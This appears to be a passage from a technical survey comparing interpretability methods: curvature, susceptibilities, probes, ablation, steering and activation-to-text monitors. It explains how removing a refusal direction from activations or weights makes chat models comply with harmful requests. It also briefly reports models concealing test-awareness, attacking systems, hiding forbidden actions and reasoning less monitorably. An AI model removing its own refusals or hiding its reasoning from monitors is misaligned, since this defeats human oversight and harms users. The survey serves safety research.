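Researchers can roughly interpret the sign of a susceptibility after subtracting each component's average. If the susceptibility is negative, weight changes that make the token less likely tend to raise the overall loss, so the component seems to help predict the token. If it is positive, weight changes that make the token more likely tend to raise the overall loss, so the component seems to suppress the token.

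A quadratic loss again shows the connection to curvature. Take a component with one weight, and suppose that the average loss has curvature μ and the loss on one token has curvature m. If the samples have variance s, the susceptibility is

χ = −½μ(m − μ)s².

The slope of the token's loss has no effect because the samples spread equally in both directions. A token has a negative susceptibility if its loss curves more sharply than average. But the factor μ means a direction with no average curvature contributes nothing, however sharply the token's loss curves along it. Susceptibilities sampled with ordinary text can therefore miss a rare behavior for the same reason averaged curvature does.

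Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every attention head in the same small transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the results. The first pattern was similar for all heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second.

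The second pattern separated the heads known to work together on induction from all the others in four independently trained models. It accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. Known mechanisms can therefore appear in small components of the data, and someone searching for an unknown behavior might not know which component to examine. The third pattern partly matched the heads involved in closing brackets, but less clearly.

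The susceptibilities correlated very little with how much removing a head raised a token's loss. Baker and colleagues see this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. But susceptibilities also cannot replace the necessity test, since a large one does not show that removing the head would damage the behavior. The researchers name the quality of the SGLD samples as the main limitation. Each component also needs its own sampling run, so studying large models takes a lot of compute.

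Some evidence suggests that the method finds meaningful groups of tokens in another model. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in the 14-million-weight Pythia model. Half of the groups matched features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts, had found in the 70-million-weight version. The other half could be patterns the autoencoder missed, patterns specific to the smaller model, or noise.

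### Changing a mechanism through its training data

*Patterning* uses susceptibilities in reverse, to choose training data that will strengthen or weaken a mechanism. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change Δh in the data changes the components' average losses by about χΔh. To produce a desired change Δμ, Wang and Murfet use

Δh = χ⁺Δμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data.

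They first applied this to induction. They found the tokens most strongly associated with the induction heads in Baker and colleagues' second pattern, then gave these tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight in the loss, training four new models for each weighting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights, the heads formed sooner, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

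Many of the selected tokens completed repeated sequences, so removing them from the loss would probably prevent induction regardless of how they were selected. Comparing these models with ones trained after removing tokens found by a simple search for repeated sequences would show how much the susceptibilities added.

The second experiment is closer to a safety problem because its networks behave identically in training but differently afterwards. The networks learned to judge whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore reach perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting or by only checking that the two counts were equal. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned.

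In singular learning theory, if two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet work from the hypothesis that ordinary training does something similar. They looked for training examples whose susceptibilities differed most between networks that checked nesting and networks that counted. They then generated more examples of two types and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

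| Added examples | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal in number | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

Adding almost-nested sequences made all 100 networks learn to count, as predicted. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of each parenthesis made more networks check nesting, as intended, but did not have the intended effect on the LLC. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction. The susceptibilities thus helped find data that changed what the networks learned, but did not reliably predict its effect on the LLC. Adding the same number of unusual sequences chosen without susceptibilities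 would test whether the measurements were necessary.

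## How curvature compares with methods that read activations

Methods that read activations locate a behavior in a model's computation on particular inputs, while curvature locates it in the weights. The two are linked because changing a component's weights has exactly the same effect as patching the resulting change into its output. The most direct comparison so far looked at bracket matching in a language model with a billion weights. Curvature and the effect of ablation changed together during training, but much of that agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. For monitoring, Anthropic's interpretability team now favors tools that translate activations into text.

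### Probes, patching, steering directions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. To find where a model represents harmfulness, researchers record its activations on labeled harmful and harmless requests and fit a probe at each layer. This takes little computation, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

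The information a probe finds may not even result from training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, fitted probes to Pythia-1B as it read strings of nested brackets. Before training, when the model's weights were still random, a probe on an early layer explained 86% of the variation in how many brackets were open. But for the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, the share explained rose from 3% to 68% during training.

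Ablation and activation patching test whether a behavior depends on a component. Researchers replace the component's output, run the rest of the network and measure how the prediction changes. They need prompts that produce the behavior, a numerical measure of it, and at least one run for each component.

The result depends on what replaces the activation. If a head adds 5 to the logit for "Sorry" on every prompt, replacing its output with zero lowers that logit by 5, but replacing it with the head's average output changes nothing. The result also depends on which layer is patched. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, patching after the last layer restored nearly the whole refusal margin, but it would have done so wherever the damage was.

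Steering directions locate a behavior in a direction of the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones and scaled the result to length one. Call this vector r. Removing it from every activation h,

h′ = h − r(rᵀh),

made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The method needs only a few hundred prompts and no gradients.

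The same removal is also a weight edit. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, Arditi and colleagues replaced W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW).

The change to each matrix has the form −s·rvᵀ, where v has length one and s is the length of rᵀW. K-FAC uses weight directions of the same form, so researchers could measure the curvature k of a refusal loss along rvᵀ. They could then compare the predicted increase in loss from deleting that component, ½ks², with the actual increase. The prediction could easily fail, because the edit is large and changes many layers at once.

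Later work revised the claim that refusal has a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients instead of averages to search for refusal directions. They found several independent directions that control refusal, and multidimensional cones in which every direction controls it. They also found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them. Removing one refusal direction therefore does not show that it is the only one.

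Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing a behavior in advance. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers then look for dictionary entries, called features, that respond to a recognizable concept. Training requires many activations but no labels. Barez and colleagues list failure modes in their survey, including features that never activate, duplicated features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Researchers must still ablate a feature to show that a behavior depends on it.

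Some researchers doubt that the second network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a model's own neurons are its natural units. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image classifier were interpretable, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that MLP neurons in language models are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

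If they are right, researchers could measure curvature neuron by neuron, since each MLP neuron corresponds to particular rows and columns of the weight matrices. K-FAC's eigenvectors generally mix many neurons, which makes its directions harder to interpret.

### Why a weight change is also an activation change

Suppose researchers change a component's weights by u, which changes its output on an input x by Δo(x). They would get the same predictions by leaving the weights alone and adding Δo(x) to the component's output at every token position, because every later component would receive the same inputs and apply the same function to them. Ji and colleagues prove this identity for changes of any size.

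The reverse does not hold, because a single weight change must produce the output changes on all inputs at once. For example, if a component multiplies its input by a weight w, raising w by 1 raises the output by 1 when the input is 1 and by 2 when the input is 2. Patching can raise the output by 1 in both cases, which no change to w can do. Patching can therefore show that an activation matters even if no small edit to the component would produce the same effect.

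The identity also explains why curvature and ablation should be related. Suppose the same component receives the input 1, so its output is w, and the loss has curvature 4 with respect to that output. The curvature with respect to w is then also 4, whatever the value of w. Scaling the output by 1 + g changes it by gw, so the curvature with respect to g, which Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher, is 4w².

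Setting g = −1 ablates the component completely. If the loss is quadratic, this raises it by ½ × 4w² = 2w², which is 2 when w = 1 and 0.02 when w = 0.1. The gain Fisher reflects this hundredfold difference because it includes the size of the output, whereas the curvature along the weight is 4 in both cases. The gain Fisher is twice the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage, applied to a whole component instead of a single weight.

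If later layers become twice as sensitive to the component's output, both the curvature along w and the effect of ablation double. Curvature and ablation can therefore rise and fall together during training even when curvature is a poor way to rank components at any one time.

### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested these relationships on a task with a known solution. The model read strings with up to four types of bracket, such as "( [ ] { } )". Whenever a closing bracket came next, the model had to predict its type. A program can do this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open.

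Pythia-1B was not trained specifically for this task, and its final accuracy was only 59.5%. Most of its errors were less serious than that figure implies, because in 77% of them it predicted an opening bracket, which is usually also a legal continuation. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one highest at 86% of positions.

The model has 144 components: eight attention heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers. The researchers first looked for the components responsible using interventions alone. They ablated each component, then restored components to an ablated model one at a time until it recovered 80% of the original difference between the logits for correct and incorrect closing brackets. After further tests, they assigned roles to 26 components in five stages:

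1. The MLP and all eight heads in the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers update the record of open brackets.
3. Five heads in later layers read which type of bracket has to close.
4. One MLP converts this type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

They checked the second stage by removing only the 24 dimensions that represented the stack from the outputs of the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 dimensions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. With the random removals as a proper baseline, this is strong evidence that the stack dimensions are necessary for the task, but the test did not measure effects on other abilities.

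### Measuring curvature without K-FAC

For every component, Ji and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions before and after a weight change as the behavioral loss. They measured each weight change relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix.

Their main measure was the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix F and also the sum of its diagonal entries. They used half this sum, which does not affect rankings. The trace equals the average of zᵀFz over random directions z whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, so they could estimate it from exact products of F with 64 such directions, without K-FAC's approximations.

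They repeated this for all 144 components at all 154 public training checkpoints. They also limited how far the weights could move. Among other conditions, the divergence could not exceed 0.02, and accuracy could not change by more than 2 percentage points.

This also showed how far the quadratic approximation holds. For 33 components, the table gives the typical gap between the actual average divergence and the average predicted from curvature when every weight moved at random.

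| Typical size of the move, relative to the weights | Gap from the quadratic prediction |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.65% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 9.8% |

The approximation was thus accurate for fairly large random moves. It may still be inaccurate for deleting a chosen direction, because a random move spreads over millions of directions and goes only a short way along each steep one.

### How well curvature tracked ablation

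Ji and colleagues then compared how each component's curvature and ablation effect changed between neighboring checkpoints. They measured the ablation effect by the divergence that ablation caused, and adjusted for changes in the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step. For the Fisher trace, the median rank correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. A subset of 33 components gave 0.55 on both the original strings and a second set.

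To see how much of this was specific to each component, they also compared the component's curvature with the median ablation effect of all components and with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random. The table gives the median correlations between changes. The soft count is the quadratic estimate of the LLC.

| Curvature measure | Component's own ablation effect | Median ablation effect | Random other component |
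|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Soft count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The Fisher trace followed the whole model's trend almost as closely as it followed the component's own effect. A likely reason is that, by an exact accounting, only 21% of the change in the trace came from the component's own weights, while 44% came from later weights and 35% from earlier ones. A component's curvature can therefore rise because of changes elsewhere in the network, which is a serious problem for using that rise to locate a newly learned behavior.

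The gain Fisher did much better, with a correlation of 0.97 with ablation. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for it, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining correlation with ablation (0.07 for changes). The close match is less surprising than it may seem, because the gain Fisher describes a small reduction in a component's output and ablation is a complete one. Deleting a component could still have had a very different effect from the one its local curvature predicts, but in this model it mostly did not. The result supports weighting curvature by the size of what researchers plan to remove.

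The soft count was specific to individual components but was least accurate for the most important ones. Its correlation with ablation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. As these 26 became more important, their effect grew mainly along directions that were already steep. A direction adds at most ½ to the count however steep it becomes, so the count barely changed. For the same reason, the count could miss a component that refusal came to depend on.

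For someone auditing a finished model, the ranking at the final checkpoint is more relevant than changes during training. At that checkpoint, the rank correlation between LLC estimates and ablation effects across the 144 components was 0.64 on artificial strings but 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text, but the comparison requires only ablation effects, not a known circuit. The drop therefore suggests that results from artificial strings may not generalize.

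Part of the 0.64 may also reflect component size. Each MLP has 16 times as many weights as a head. Among the 33 components measured in detail, every MLP had a higher Fisher trace at the final checkpoint than any head. Ranking the heads alone would remove this effect.

### Redundant heads

The eight heads in the first layer have overlapping roles. Removing all of them together does far more damage than the total from removing each one separately. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing them together.

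Ji and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. A network with weights a = b = 1 outputs a + b − ab, which equals 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. If u and v are the changes to a and b, the squared error is u²v². All its second derivatives are zero at the trained weights, so even the exact Hessian of both weights together would not reveal their joint role.

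They also measured how each component's effect on the predictions depends on another component, by scaling both outputs slightly and isolating the part of the joint response that the separate responses didn't explain. For 43 pairs related to the circuit, this measure correlated with the extra effect of ablating both components together at only 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings. For matched control pairs, the correlation was 0.05. The signal appeared in every set, but it is too weak to identify redundant components reliably. Testing all 10,296 pairs would also take much more computation than testing the 144 components individually.

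Ablation has the same weakness when researchers remove one component at a time. They found the redundancy here by ablating the heads as a group, which requires some idea of which components belong together.

### Langevin samples that left the neighborhood

Published LLC estimates for language models usually rely on samples from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull.

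Most directions are nearly flat, so only the pull limits how far the samples travel along them. Small movements along millions of such directions can add up to a very different model. The theory is about the neighborhood of the trained weights, which an estimate from these samples does not describe.

As training progressed, however, the estimates did track how well a probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, with an adjusted correlation of 0.46. None of the local measures tracked this. The estimates also had a correlation of 0.50 with the first correction to the quadratic approximation, which grows with the fourth power of the distance moved. Ji and colleagues interpret this correction as another trend shared across the model, one that doesn't identify a component's role.

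Even the quadratic version of the LLC estimate had no natural value. Lowering the curvature threshold tenfold multiplied the soft count by about four, and the count never leveled off. The eigenvalues have no gap between directions the model uses and those it doesn't, so any count of important directions depends on the chosen threshold.

The study covers one model and one artificial task, and its histories of the Fisher trace depend on the units used for weight changes. For seven components, the researchers measured weight changes relative to each checkpoint's own weights as well as relative to the final weights. The two sets of histories had a median rank correlation of only 0.60.

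### Finding a fact and editing it

Causal tracing, a form of patching, adds noise to the name of a fact's subject and then restores activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that these results barely help predict which layer is best to edit when changing the fact.

The identity between weight changes and patches helps explain this. An edit succeeds if it adds the right change to the residual stream before the model produces its answer. Several layers can do that, regardless of which one supplied the original fact. CrispEdit, which writes new facts into flat directions, is an extreme case. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the old information was.

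Location may matter more for removing information permanently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) compared edits to components chosen by causal tracing with edits to the MLPs that look up a fact about the subject. Edits to those MLPs held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the fact. This suggests that a localization method should identify both which components affect the output and which step of the computation they perform.

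Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested localization more directly in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*. In one benchmark, they trained a small, known set of weights to store a new text, then checked whether each method could find those weights. In the other, they removed the neurons each method selected and measured how much the model forgot of texts it had memorized during its original training.

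The two benchmarks ranked five methods consistently. Methods adapted from pruning did well on both. These methods learn a multiplier for each neuron and push as many multipliers as possible toward zero while the model still recites the text. But even the successful methods selected neurons that also affected other memorized texts, so they passed the necessity test more clearly than the selectivity test.

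None of the five methods ranked weights by K-FAC curvature, but the planted-memory benchmark would be a good test of it. Averaging and confident predictions can both make the planted weights look flat, and the benchmark would show whether K-FAC can still find them.

### What interpretability teams use

Large interpretability teams have moved toward methods with quick practical uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress empirically. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain models fully by splitting them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

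One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their behavior. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that investigating incidents, including those where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, often depends on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

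Lindsey thinks a complete account of a model's mechanisms is hard to achieve but translating activations into text is tractable. Anthropic now uses such translations in some of its production monitors, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two copies of the model under study, one that learns to describe an activation in words and another that learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. The researchers train both copies with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

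Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. It also helped automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to the model's training data. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a plausible description could still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

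A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, is closer to curvature. It averages the derivatives that link an intermediate layer to the model's later computation, and uses the result to read out concepts at that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that derivatives from some token positions were noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, averages each group separately, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Grouping examples this way might also help with curvature, where a single average can hide a rare behavior.

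Curvature is poorly suited to monitoring. It describes a model's weights, which are the same for every input, so it cannot show whether the model is deceiving a particular user. It is better suited to deciding how to change a model, for example which weights to protect during fine-tuning or where to make an edit. The table compares what each method requires and what it can establish.

| Method | Data needed | Cost | What it locates | Causal support | Main use |
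|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Labeled examples | Low | A layer or activation direction | None without an intervention | Testing whether information is present |
| Ablation and patching | Prompts and a measure of the behavior | At least one run per component | A head, MLP or activation | Direct, but can miss redundant parts | Identifying circuits |
| Steering directions | Two contrasting sets of prompts | Low | An activation direction | Direct, once researchers add or remove it | Changing behavior, including removing refusals |
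| Sparse autoencoders | Many activations, no labels | High: training a second network | A learned feature | None without an intervention | Finding concepts not chosen in advance |
| Activations to text | Many activations, no labels | High: training two copies of the model | Information at one layer and token | None without an independent check | Audits and monitoring |
| K-FAC curvature | Text that uses the behavior | Moderate: gradients over a large sample | A weight direction within one matrix | Predicts small changes; deletion needs a test | Compression, editing and unlearning |
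| LLC estimates | Text that uses the behavior | High: a sampling run per component | A component or whole model | Indirect | Studying how mechanisms form in training |

Researchers can combine these methods to make up for some of their weaknesses. For refusal, they could find an activation direction with a few hundred prompts, use ablation to identify the components that write to it, and measure exact curvature only in those components' weights. They would then not have to rank curvature across the whole model, where differences in scale and trends shared by all components make comparisons unreliable. This approach would still miss any refusal mechanism that does not use the chosen direction.
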